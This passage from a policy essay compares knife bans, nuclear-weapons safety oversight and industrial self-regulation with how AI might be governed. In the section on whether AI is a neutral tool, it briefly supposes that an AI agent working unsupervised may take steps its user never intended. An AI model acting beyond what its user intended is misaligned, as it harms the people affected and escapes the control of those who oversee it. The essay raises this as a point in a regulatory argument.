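In England and Wales it is a crime to carry a knife in public without a good reason, unless it is a folding pocketknife with a blade of three inches or less. Whether someone may carry any other knife depends on their reason, so a chef can take to work a knife that would get a teenager arrested outside a nightclub. Shops may not sell knives to anyone under 18. In the year to December 2024, courts convicted 11,687 adults and 1,992 children of possessing a blade or point, according to the *Knife Licensing Consultation Options Assessment* (2025) from the Home Office, the interior ministry.

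Ministers have also banned particular designs. Zombie-style knives, long pointed blades with features such as serrations or spikes, became illegal in September 2024. Ninja swords followed in August 2025, with a ban that ministers told the UK Parliament (2025) would cover making, importing, selling and owning them. According to IBTimes UK's *Ninja Swords To Be Banned In The UK From August*, owners could hand in their swords for compensation that July, unless they had bought them after ministers announced the ban. Hardly anyone needs such a weapon, so these bans inconvenience few people, but they also remove only a tiny fraction of the blades an attacker could get. When the Home Office consulted on the ninja sword ban, respondents commonly said it was unlikely to reduce knife crime overall.

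The sword ban followed the murder of 16-year-old Ronan Kanda in Wolverhampton in 2022. Other teenagers killed him near his home after mistaking him for someone else. The UK government's *‘Ronan’s Law’ to see toughest crackdown yet on knife sales online* (2025) reports that the killers bought weapons online and collected them from a post office on the day of the attack, without anyone checking their age or identity. One of them had bought more than 20 knives online, sometimes using his mother's ID.

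The makers of those knives could hardly have known about this, but the sellers had the orders. A retailer that sees one customer buy a dozen machetes has a warning that the police do not have, so the knife trade does hold some useful inside knowledge. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 will make online retailers report bulk purchases to the police and check buyers' ages more strictly. On 25 November 2026 the government went further. The Home Office's *World leading licensing scheme for knife sellers* (2026) sets out plans to license every business and private individual who sells knives. Licences would probably last three years, and the police could revoke them. Ministers still have to put the scheme into law.

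The British Retail Consortium, quoted in the UK government's *Consultation on licensing for knife sales*, said that many retailers had already signed a voluntary agreement with the Home Office on responsible sales. But the Home Office believes that children typically get knives from people who resell them through social media, and these resellers have no reason to sign such an agreement. Respectable firms would still have to pay for the new licences. The housewares trade body BHETA warned its members in its *Final Reminder* (2026) that the scheme could cover sellers of cutlery and garden tools.

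### What the crime figures can show

Knife crime in England and Wales has been falling. The Office for National Statistics, or ONS, gives these figures for the two most recent years:

| | Year to June 2025 | Year to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-recorded knife offences | 51,567 | 48,615 | −6% |
| Homicides with a knife or sharp instrument | about 197 | 179 | −9% |
| Hospital admissions for assault with a sharp object | 3,509 | 3,218 | −8% |
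| All homicides | 519 | 512 | −1% |
| Firearm offences | 5,477 | 5,065 | −8% |

The fall is probably real, because hospitals count their patients independently of the police. Its cause is much less clear. Firearm offences fell by as much as knife offences, although a ban on swords does not restrict guns. The UK government was also running a pilot that used new mapping technology to target the places where knife crime is most concentrated. Homicides by other means rose by about 11, which might mean a few attackers switched weapons but could easily be chance.

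The type of weapon is a better clue. Between the year to March 2024 and the year to March 2025, homicides with kitchen knives fell by 11%, from 107 to 95, according to the ONS. Homicides with all other sharp instruments fell by 29%, from 154 to 110. Teenage victims accounted for 32 of the total fall of 56. This is roughly what one would expect if the ban on zombie-style knives had worked, since ministers aimed it at weapons that appeal to young men. But the ban was in force for only about half of the second year, and the "other" group includes blades that the police never identified. The ONS also warns that such small numbers fluctuate.

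Even a completely successful ban on exotic blades, such as machetes and combat knives, would not prevent most knife homicides. The BBC's *Majority of teen homicide victims killed by blade, says ONS* reports that in 2023–24 the killer used a kitchen knife in 42% of knife homicides, a machete in 7% and a combat or military-style knife in 5%.

Britain could evaluate its sales rules better if it collected better data. The police have no legal duty to record what type of knife an offender used or where it came from. In a survey of law enforcement, 57% of respondents did not know of, had not investigated or had never come across a crime committed with a knife bought online. The Home Office therefore calls the effect of licensing uncertain, and supports the policy partly with American studies of gun dealers. Those studies are weak support, because people who cannot buy a knife can usually take one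 from a kitchen, while guns are harder to find. The department put the cost of licensing all sellers at about £31 million, and of licensing only online sellers at about £3 million, but could not estimate how many crimes either would prevent. *Knife licensing will do nothing to stop violent crime* (Adler, 2026) goes further than this evidence allows, because nobody has shown either that licensing will work or that it will fail.

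Scotland has the most encouraging long-term record, mainly from rules on carrying knives. A special police unit formed in 2005 combined education for young men with stiff penalties for carrying knives. The homicide rate fell from 26.3 per million people in 2005 to 10.65 in 2015–16, with the largest fall in encounters between young men in public places. *Falls in Scottish homicide* (Crichton, 2017) concludes that keeping weapons out of immediate reach appears to have caused the fall. Homicide also fell in England and Wales over that decade, though less steeply, so the Scottish programme probably explains only part of the fall in Scotland.

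### The doctors and the chefs

In 2005 Emma Hern, Will Glazebrook and Mike Beckett, three emergency doctors at West Middlesex University Hospital in London, called in the *BMJ* for the government to ban the public sale of long pointed kitchen knives. They said attackers used these knives in half of all stabbings and could too easily grab them on impulse. A knife with a blunt tip can still slice bread, but it is much harder to push into someone's chest.

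The doctors lacked expertise in cooking, so they asked ten chefs whether a long knife needed a point. The chefs' answers suggested that a pointed knife under 5 centimetres long could do the same work. It was sensible for doctors, who treated the victims, to identify the hazard and for chefs, who used knives all day, to judge how much the safeguard would hinder their work. Knife makers had no special part in either. But ten chefs are not many, and others soon disagreed. The Caterer's *Chefs puncture bid to ban long knives* (2005) quotes Michael Caines, a chef with a Michelin star, who said that a sharp point on a long knife helped with onions and other vegetables.

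Farrell and Davies (2025) revived the proposal at the University of Leeds in *The Case for Banning Pointed Knives*. They suggest replacing pointed knives gradually, starting with public consultation, then a ban on sales and an exchange scheme, and finally a complete ban. They also cite a survey of 1,700 people by the cutlery brand Viners, in which home cooks found no real drawback in rounded knives. Viners sells rounded knives, so it has an interest in that finding.

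Outsiders can exaggerate too. Farrell and Davies describe the survey of ten chefs as "comprehensive interviews", and report that short pointed knives had no significant advantage over rounded ones. But the chefs compared short pointed knives with long ones, and thought a short point was useful. Farrell and Davies also list halved homicide rates as an effect of the ban. If they mean all homicides, even preventing every killing with a sharp instrument would not be enough, because those made up 262 of the 570 homicides in the year they use.

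The physical case for rounded tips is stronger. *Surviving stabbing*, a paper on the physiology of knife wounds, argues that restricting pointed blades would probably do far more good than removing zombie-style knives, because a round-ended blade does not easily penetrate tissue. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for the police, lists a research project on round-ended kitchen knives. The project's publications include a preliminary laboratory study by Nichols-Drew and colleagues (2020) of the damage that rounded knives do to clothing. Laboratory tests cannot predict what an angry person will do when the only knife within reach has a round tip. Farrell and Davies themselves say that knife-replacement schemes still need to be evaluated.

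Much depends on how many attackers would use another weapon instead. Farrell and Davies cite a 2009 review in which offenders changed their methods in only about one in five evaluations of crime prevention. They also argue that the substitutes are worse weapons, since screwdrivers are usually in a shed and bottles are awkward to fight with. Homicide figures give this some support. About half of all homicides in England and Wales in the year to March 2025 arose from a quarrel, a revenge attack or a loss of temper, and someone in a rage may not go to the shed for a screwdriver. Crichton compares this to Britain's switch to a far less poisonous household gas, after which suicides fell even though suicidal people could have used another method.

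The gas example undermines the claim that danger lies only in the user's intent, because what is within reach during the few minutes an impulse lasts also matters. A maker can therefore reduce the harm from stabbings without knowing anything about them, and a regulator could require a rounded tip without learning any trade secrets. The stronger objections are practical. Old pointed knives would remain in kitchens for decades unless people exchanged them, and cooks would lose the use of a sharp point. In London, attackers used the knife to injure someone in only 26% of knife offences in the year to June 2026, so a safer tip would do little about the threats that make up the rest.

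### Is AI a neutral tool?

Many people in the AI industry make the knife argument about their own products. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* (2023) summarised their view that AI is a neutral, general-purpose technology, so governments should spread it widely and strengthen defences wherever someone might misuse it. In an analogy its author called too glib, critics of the newly invented hammer demand a licence for every buyer. The hammer industry replies that the state should punish assault instead, and this works because most people do not hit one another with hammers.

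The same critics disliked a 2023 American executive order that singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a limit they called arbitrary. The limit resembles a ban on blades over a certain length, because the amount of training and the length of a blade are both easy to measure but only loosely related to harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a more careful version in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and expect its effects on society to take decades. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient to catastrophes. They argue that drastic measures against an imagined superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

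The argument works well for some uses of AI. Writing a fraudulent letter with a chatbot is much the same crime as writing it by hand. Whoever writes the rules for a particular use can also learn from people who work in that field, as the doctors learned from the chefs.

Punishing misuse works less well when the AI system can act for itself. A knife does nothing until someone picks it up, but an AI agent can work unsupervised for hours and may take steps its user never intended. Punishing bad intent would not prevent that harm. A person with a knife can also attack only people nearby, whereas one person with voice-cloning software could call thousands of families in a night. If a future model could help someone cause a catastrophe, the threat of prison would be a poor safeguard even if it deterred nearly everyone. States do not rely on such threats for nuclear weapons, which they keep to themselves.

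A knife also stays the same after its sale, while an AI company can keep changing a model that it runs on its own computers. An official's test results therefore soon go out of date. But the company can also see how customers use the model, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, so it is more like the online retailer that holds the order records than the knife maker. Once a company lets people download a model's weights, it loses most of that control. The model is then more like a knife that has already been sold, except that anyone can copy or retrain it. Any safeguard that depends on the company has to be in place before release.

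## What does the history of nuclear weapons show?

The US government owns the country's nuclear weapons, so it does not have to argue about safety with a manufacturer that wants to sell more of them. But insiders and outsiders still disagreed. The insiders were government laboratories, their contractors and the armed forces, and the outsiders who pressed them were mostly members of Congress and independent scientists.

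### The scientists' warning

Some of the people who built the atomic bomb warned about it before anyone had tested one. On 11 June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, finished a secret report for the government. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) claimed no authority over policy, but felt obliged to speak because they knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They argued that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years, because physicists everywhere knew the basic facts, and that no country could monopolise the world's uranium. They thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union took four.

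In the Franck Report of June 1945, seven Manhattan Project scientists urged the US government to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of other nations, in a desert or on a barren island, before using it against Japan. They thought a surprise attack would destroy the trust that countries would need to agree on controls, which might begin with rationing uranium.

The Franck Report of June 1945 was wrong about some things. It predicted a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in about ten years, but the first test, five weeks later, was already that powerful. The army limited what each laboratory could learn about the others' work, which may explain part of the error. The report also misjudged public opinion, a subject on which physicists had no special knowledge. It questioned whether Americans would support the first use of such a weapon on civilians, but in a Gallup poll that August, 85% approved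 of the bombings.

Their advice came too late. On 1 June a committee of officials and advisers had already concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Four physicists who advised that committee, including Robert Oppenheimer, considered and rejected a demonstration. They too wrote that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions.

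Leo Szilard, one of the seven in Chicago, tried again in July. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which he and 69 others signed, asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Neither Truman nor the secretary of war saw it before the first bomb fell. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, concludes that the officials probably used the lists to retaliate.

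These scientists had the kind of knowledge that Schmidt thinks outsiders lack, but it gave them no influence over the decision. They were also insiders who wanted more restraint than the government did, so an insider's bias does not always favour using the technology.

### One agency with two jobs

After the war the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers help run atomic energy. Many project scientists lobbied against it, and this time they won. Legislators thought the bomb was too important and too dangerous to leave to generals or the market, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put five civilians in charge of a new Atomic Energy Commission. The commission owned the material for bombs and the plants that made it. Companies and universities could run its plants and laboratories under contract, but they could not own the material or patent a weapon.

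Congress also set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the commission. Ramey explains in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the 1954 version of the act required the commission and the Defense Department to keep this committee "fully and currently informed". The committee took this to include pending decisions, but the Defense Department's procedures covered only "significant" matters. Although the committee had a legal right to the information, it relied on insiders to decide what was worth reporting.

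The 1954 act also let private companies own nuclear reactors under licence, which gave the commission a conflict of interest. It had to promote nuclear power and also decide how safe a reactor must be, though every strict rule made the new industry more expensive. At long public hearings in 1972 and 1973, researchers from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work as promised. Critics accused the commission of playing down such doubts to protect the industry. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and split its work between the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the safety of civilian reactors, and a separate agency for energy research and weapons. The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) recounts this history.

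Even after the split, the agency that inherited the weapons plants continued both to run them and to set their safety rules. It became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

### Playing percentages

Early atomic bombs were fairly safe in a crash because crews kept the nuclear core apart from the explosives until they needed it. In the late 1950s the laboratories introduced sealed weapons, with the core already inside. These were quicker to use, but if the explosives went off in an accident, they could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. In August 1958 an officer assured President Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified records.

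Scientists at the weapons laboratories were less confident. In 1959 Carl Carlson, a young physicist at Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, apparently drafted a study of the risks. It concluded that as long as the armed forces wanted weapons ready for instant use, safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". Carlson knew how the bombs worked but had to collect accident records from armed services that were reluctant to share them. He recommended that the Defense Department set up a channel to pass on reports of every accident. Designers and users each had only part of the evidence, much as the people at GM did with the faulty ignition switch.

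Only the laboratories could deal with some of the hazards. A nuclear bomb works by setting off conventional explosive at several points at exactly the same moment, which squeezes the core evenly. A bullet or a fire might set off the explosive at just one point. A weapon is one-point safe if such an accident would cause practically no nuclear explosion, and American rules came to require that the chance of a nuclear explosion equal to more than four pounds of TNT be below one in a million. A test in the Nevada desert in December 1957 revealed a fault that no inspector could have found by reading documents. Scientists set off a device's explosive at one point, and the blast was equal to about 500 tons of TNT, far more than they had expected.

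On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The breakup pulled out safety pins that a crew would normally remove by tugging on cords. One bomb then went through most of the steps that lead to an explosion, but a switch that a crew member would have had to set was still on "safe". The other bomb fell without its parachute, so its main battery never started. The impact turned that bomb's switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts inside.

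The switch on the first bomb worked as intended, but the same type of switch had failed in other incidents, and the second bomb showed that a crash could move it. In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised weapon safety at Sandia, wrote that a single "dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. KVPR (2013) reported his words after the journalist Eric Schlosser found the document while researching his book *Command and Control*.

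Two years before the B-52 crash, the general in charge of the bombers had complained that the cords got in the way of operations. That was a good reason to remove them, though not the most important one. Engineers were already removing them when the crash happened.

### Locks on the bombs

Members of the Joint Committee were at least as worried about someone using a weapon without authorization as about accidents like the one at Goldsboro. Late in 1960 several of them toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, and saw American bombs on allied aircraft guarded by little more than a lone American sentry. Agnew knew that laboratory engineers were working on a coded lock that would keep a weapon from arming until someone entered the right numbers. The committee urged President Kennedy to adopt these locks, which engineers call permissive action links.

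According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy wondered whether American control of these weapons "actually conformed to law", and stopped sending more of them to allies until plans for the locks were under way. The locks were meant to stop an ally from seizing a weapon, or a disturbed soldier from firing one. On 6 June 1962 Kennedy ordered them for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those in American hands (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). The following March the programme received the highest national priority (National Security Council, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963).

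Many officers disliked the locks because a lost code or a jammed mechanism could disable a weapon in wartime, and the navy's submarine missiles went without them for decades. The officers knew more than Kennedy about operating the weapons, but their responsibility was to make sure the weapons would fire when ordered. Kennedy also had to worry about weapons firing without an order. An engineer could estimate how often a lock would jam, but only someone responsible for both dangers could decide whether the extra control was worth the risk of a jam.

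### Peurifoy's campaign

Electrical safety took much longer. In 1973 Bob Peurifoy took charge of weapon development at Sandia and, according to Schlosser, was alarmed by what he read about past accidents. His colleagues had devised a system that did not depend on a single switch. A barrier keeps stray electricity away from the detonators. Strong switches in the barrier let power through only when they receive a particular pattern of signals, which a fire or crash is very unlikely to imitate. Other parts that the bomb needs in order to explode are deliberately weak, so that in a fire they fail before the strong switches do and the bomb can't explode.

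New weapons began to include this system in the late 1970s, but thousands of older ones did not. Sandia's engineers reviewed the stockpile and found that they could not say how much heat or damage an older weapon could take, or even how unsafe it was. Senior officials replied that no weapon had ever gone off by accident, so they could do more studies and wait for better weapons to replace the old ones. NASA's managers reasoned in much the same way about the shuttle. Sandia's experts found the officials' attitude disturbing and named four types of weapon that needed urgent attention. The Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, but the same four types were still a concern in 1987, when R. N. Brodie of Sandia wrote a secret history of the programme. The National Security Archive later obtained that history.

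Peurifoy spent some 15 years pressing for weapons to be repaired or withdrawn, but the air force wanted to spend the money on other things. The argument continued despite alarming events such as a 1980 fire in North Dakota, which burned for about three hours on a loaded bomber. Only a strong wind kept the flames away from the weapons. Schlosser relies heavily on Peurifoy's own memories, so he may make Peurifoy's opponents look worse than they were, but Brodie's history independently confirms the warnings and the slow response.

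In 1990 newspapers reported some of the laboratories' concerns, and the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists for an outside review. They were Sidney Drell, who led the panel, Charles Townes, and John Foster, a former head of the Livermore weapons laboratory. That December they recommended the modern electrical system for every weapon. For weapons that aircraft carry, they also recommended fire-resistant cores and less sensitive explosives. They reported that, according to new computer calculations, the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion in some weapons was higher than experts had believed.

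The panel's main advice was close to what Peurifoy had been saying for years, but the panel answered to Congress, while he worked for a laboratory whose customer was the military. Its members understood weapons physics and had access to secret data. Without that knowledge and access, they could have done little more than repeat his complaint. In 1991, as the Cold War ended, President Bush took the bombers off alert. This did more for safety than most engineering could, because crews no longer had to keep loaded aircraft beside the runway.

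| Task | Coded locks | Electrical safety |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the hazard | Members of Congress and a Los Alamos physicist, on a tour of bases | Sandia's engineers, from accident records and tests |
| Designing the measure | Laboratory engineers | Laboratory engineers |
| Deciding how much risk to accept | President Kennedy | Defense officials, who put up with the old weapons for years |
| Overcoming resistance | Congress and the president | Congress, with help from the Drell panel |

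In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan offered a reason why the armed services needed this pressure. He studied declassified records of near misses and argued that military organisations learned too little from them because the people involved had reasons to hide mistakes or describe them as successes. Precautions could also create new dangers. In 1968 a bomber monitoring an American early-warning radar in Greenland crashed near it with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If one had caused a nuclear explosion, the radar would have gone silent, as commanders expected it to at the start of a Soviet attack.

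### The board that can only advise

Plants that made nuclear weapons had no independent safety overseer for most of the Cold War. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) describes how the government shielded these plants from outside scrutiny to maximise production, and workers, neighbours and the environment suffered serious harm. In 1988, after revelations about unsafe plants, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) notes that the law calls the energy secretary both "operator and regulator" of the plants. The Board advises the secretary in both roles.

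The Board can demand information but can only recommend changes. By law the secretary must give it "prompt and unfettered access" to the places, people and documents it considers necessary, as it reminded the secretary in April (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026). It can also require reports and investigate workers' complaints, and it has inspectors living near five sites. The secretary must answer a formal recommendation but may reject it, and the Board cannot fine a contractor or stop work. It oversees the plant in Texas where workers assemble weapons and take them apart, but not the design of the weapons, which was Peurifoy's subject.

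Advice has sometimes been enough. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board noticed that fire-fighting systems at several sites relied on cast-iron parts, which an earthquake could easily crack. According to the Board's *Improving Fire Protection at DOE's Defense Nuclear Facilities*, the Energy Department agreed and warned all its sites. But the energy secretary rejected a recommendation about the risk that a serious accident in South Carolina would expose workers to tritium, a radioactive gas. The Board then had to settle for an annual progress report, and by 2026 the department had stopped delivering it on time.

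The Board is now very weak. The law provides for five members and requires three for a quorum. The Board fell to two members when its chair retired in January 2025, and to one, Patricia Lee, when the acting chair's term ended in October (Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025)). The Spokesman-Review, citing congressional auditors, reported that the Board would lose the power to make formal recommendations after a year without a quorum. The secretary would then no longer have to respond to its advice.

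Its access has shrunk too. In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) told Congress that the department had not refused it anything in the previous six months. A year later it listed eight explicit refusals and called its difficulties "the most significant in its history" (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board). The department had shut it out of regular safety calls and had not provided draft safety rules. The Board also had to abandon a review of the electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray current during assembly, a hazard much like the one that worried Peurifoy. Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that in November the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada test site.

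In a March 2026 memo, which the Board attached to its April letter, the department argued that the Board is an adviser and not a regulator, that it may review only rules already in force, and that it has no authority over non-nuclear buildings or the safety of the weapons themselves. The first point is correct. The second looks wrong, because Congress amended the law after the department took the same position in 2018, and the new text implies that the Board will see draft documents. On the third, the department is right that the Board's authority has limits, but the department now decides what falls outside them and redacts that material, so the Board cannot check its decisions. Kwon and Casper described a similar problem with the AI models that companies use internally.

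Meanwhile, the department is making more weapons and rewriting its safety rules. In August 2026 it announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 directives and cancelled four. The department says this replaces paperwork with accountability for results. In a letter on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website (2026), legislators asked the department's inspector general whether contractors had drafted any of the changes. Nobody has shown that the refusals or the new rules have caused an accident, but the Board's inspectors are still finding hazards. After a fire at the Los Alamos plutonium plant in June, they pointed out that most of the sealed boxes in which its staff handle plutonium lack automatic fire suppression, according to Nuclear News' *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion* (2026).

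### Secrecy, ownership and luck

Secrecy is one reason nuclear weapons are an awkward guide to other technologies. It widened the information gap between insiders and the public far beyond anything in the car industry. Anyone can buy a car and crash it, but voters could not learn how close the Goldsboro accident had come to a nuclear explosion until decades later. Secrecy also limited what insiders knew about one another's work, including the Chicago scientists in 1945 and Carlson, who was missing accident reports. AI companies keep secrets too, especially about internal models, but outsiders can test what the companies release.

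The state was both regulator and insider, and it still had a conflict of interest even though there was no market. The armed forces wanted weapons that were ready to fire, the plants had production targets, and competition with the Soviet Union made delay look dangerous. A government that took over its AI companies would probably face the same pressures, particularly if it wanted their models for defence.

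The good record is also hard to interpret. No American weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, and insiders deserve much of the credit for that. But the Pentagon's list has only 32 serious accidents from 1950 to 1980. If each had the same chance of causing a nuclear explosion, 32 accidents without one would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a chance as high as 9% per accident. Some of those bombs had no core installed and could not have exploded, so the evidence is even weaker. After 1968 the official aim was an annual risk of no more than one in a million for the whole arsenal, and no accident record could confirm that this aim was met. Officials had to rely on the engineers' analysis, which is why it mattered so much that someone outside the chain of command could check it.

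### Should governments treat AI the same way?

Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor who has advised Meta, argued in the Star Tribune's *How to regulate AI?* (2023) that governments will take control of AI companies if they believe AI threatens human survival. The companies would then resemble arms makers, with security-cleared staff and close government supervision, and some governments might nationalise them. Anyone who finds this unlikely, he wrote, probably does not believe in the threat. In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed something more limited, an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

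The Spectator Australia draws the opposite lesson, arguing that the Atomic Energy Commission shows the folly of having one agency regulate every use of a technology. It says many energy analysts blame the commission and its successor for slowing the construction of reactors. Governments never set up a Department of Electricity, but wrote separate rules for houses and toasters. This is a good argument for leaving medical AI to medical regulators. It is less convincing for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because no electrical appliance could do as much damage. The article dismisses fears of malevolent superintelligences as owing more to science fiction than to science, but a model with no malevolent aims could still help someone who wanted to do harm.

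Narayanan and Kapoor object to the nuclear comparison for a different reason. They doubt that governments could limit powerful AI to a few organisations for long, and fear that trying would leave society dependent on a few companies and less able to cope with misuse. The physical differences support their doubt. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and fairly easy to track, while a thief can copy a finished model in hours. But training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, so governments could monitor training more easily than they could recover a leaked model.

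State ownership would also leave open who checks the owner. Peurifoy worked inside the laboratories, but the Pentagon would not act on much of what he knew until Congress and the Drell panel became involved. A public AI laboratory would need a similar outside body, with its own experts and access to secret work. If that body could only give advice, as the Safety Board does, a government in a hurry could ignore it.

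## Which has worked better when measured: self-policing or outside inspection?

The history of a single industry cannot show what would have happened under different rules. The United States had only one nuclear arsenal, for example, so nobody can compare it with the same arsenal under a stronger inspector. In industries with thousands of plants, researchers can compare firms that joined a self-regulation programme with firms that stayed out, or randomly choose which firms an inspector visits. Nobody seems to have tested the two approaches directly against each other, and the firms that policed themselves also had to obey ordinary laws. The best evidence on each approach separately comes from American chemical plants and workplaces, and from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

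### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole chemical industry. The American industry's trade association responded in 1989 by requiring every member to adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes set no performance targets. A firm had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a programme to save office paper might have been enough. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", let each firm grade its own progress and had never expelled one for falling short.

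Federal law requires plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so King and Lenox could measure members' pollution without relying on the association. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that amount.

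Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly. The evidence for slower improvement is less certain. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, partly because few firms had joined or left during the period. But they found no sign that membership helped. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half, and progress sped up after 1990, but mainly among firms outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned public attention towards non-members.

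Simply comparing members with non-members can mislead because firms choose whether to join. A company might join because it expects trouble cleaning up, which would make the programme look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. Suppose local pressure on a company's New Jersey plant persuades the whole company to join, including its Louisiana plant. The Louisiana plant has then joined for reasons unrelated to its own pollution, so the programme is more likely to have caused any later change there.

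Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of progress. The exact figure should be treated with some caution. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and found increases of 7% to 9% in air pollution intensity, and only in some calculations. The method also assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up the company's others. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

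The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a very different result for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they counted 304 accidents that had killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants each year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But more dangerous plants may have been more likely to join. After correcting for this, the economists estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%.

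That estimate is probably too large, because it implies that without the programme, members would have had 4.3 accidents per 100 plants, almost four times the rate at other firms. It was also significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers usually require. When the economists matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. This smaller estimate is more plausible and would still be a real benefit.

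A programme might prevent accidents but not pollution partly because an explosion destroys the firm's own equipment, stops production and raises its insurance premiums. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the property damage alone at about $26 million per accident. Workers also have good reason to cooperate, since they could be hurt. Managers can prevent many accidents by being more careful, and Responsible Care encouraged this by requiring chief executives to sign the annual reports and face their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution usually requires expensive equipment, and firms had little to gain from buying it because many of the releases were legal and the neighbours bore most of the harm.

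The trade association later tried to make its checks stricter. The programme's vice-president told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. From 2005, members also had to be certified by an outside auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. The auditors checked whether a firm had the required management system, which it could have while polluting as much as before. Firms also hired their own auditors, an arrangement that the Gujarat experiments later tested.

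### Reactors after Three Mile Island

American nuclear utilities did much better at policing themselves. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the industry's executives realised that one more bad accident anywhere could close all their plants. That December they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the political scientist Joseph Rees studied in a 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*. Every couple of years, INPO sends a team to each plant to grade it. The team includes engineers on loan from other utilities, who can recognise a badly run control room. The public doesn't see the grades, but chief executives learn one another's at an annual meeting, where a poor grade is humiliating.

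Reactors then became more reliable. The average American reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980, and fewer than twice a year by the early 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much. Every nuclear utility joined, so there were no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem is typical of self-regulation in concentrated industries. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also imposing many new rules during those years.

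INPO's peer pressure was backed by a public regulator. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. King and Lenox, who compare INPO with Responsible Care, borrow Rees's description of the commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They add that government regulation limited competition between utilities, so a company could help a neighbour without losing customers to it.

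Peer inspectors can still miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin lining. Neither INPO's peer inspectors nor federal inspectors had caught the damage.

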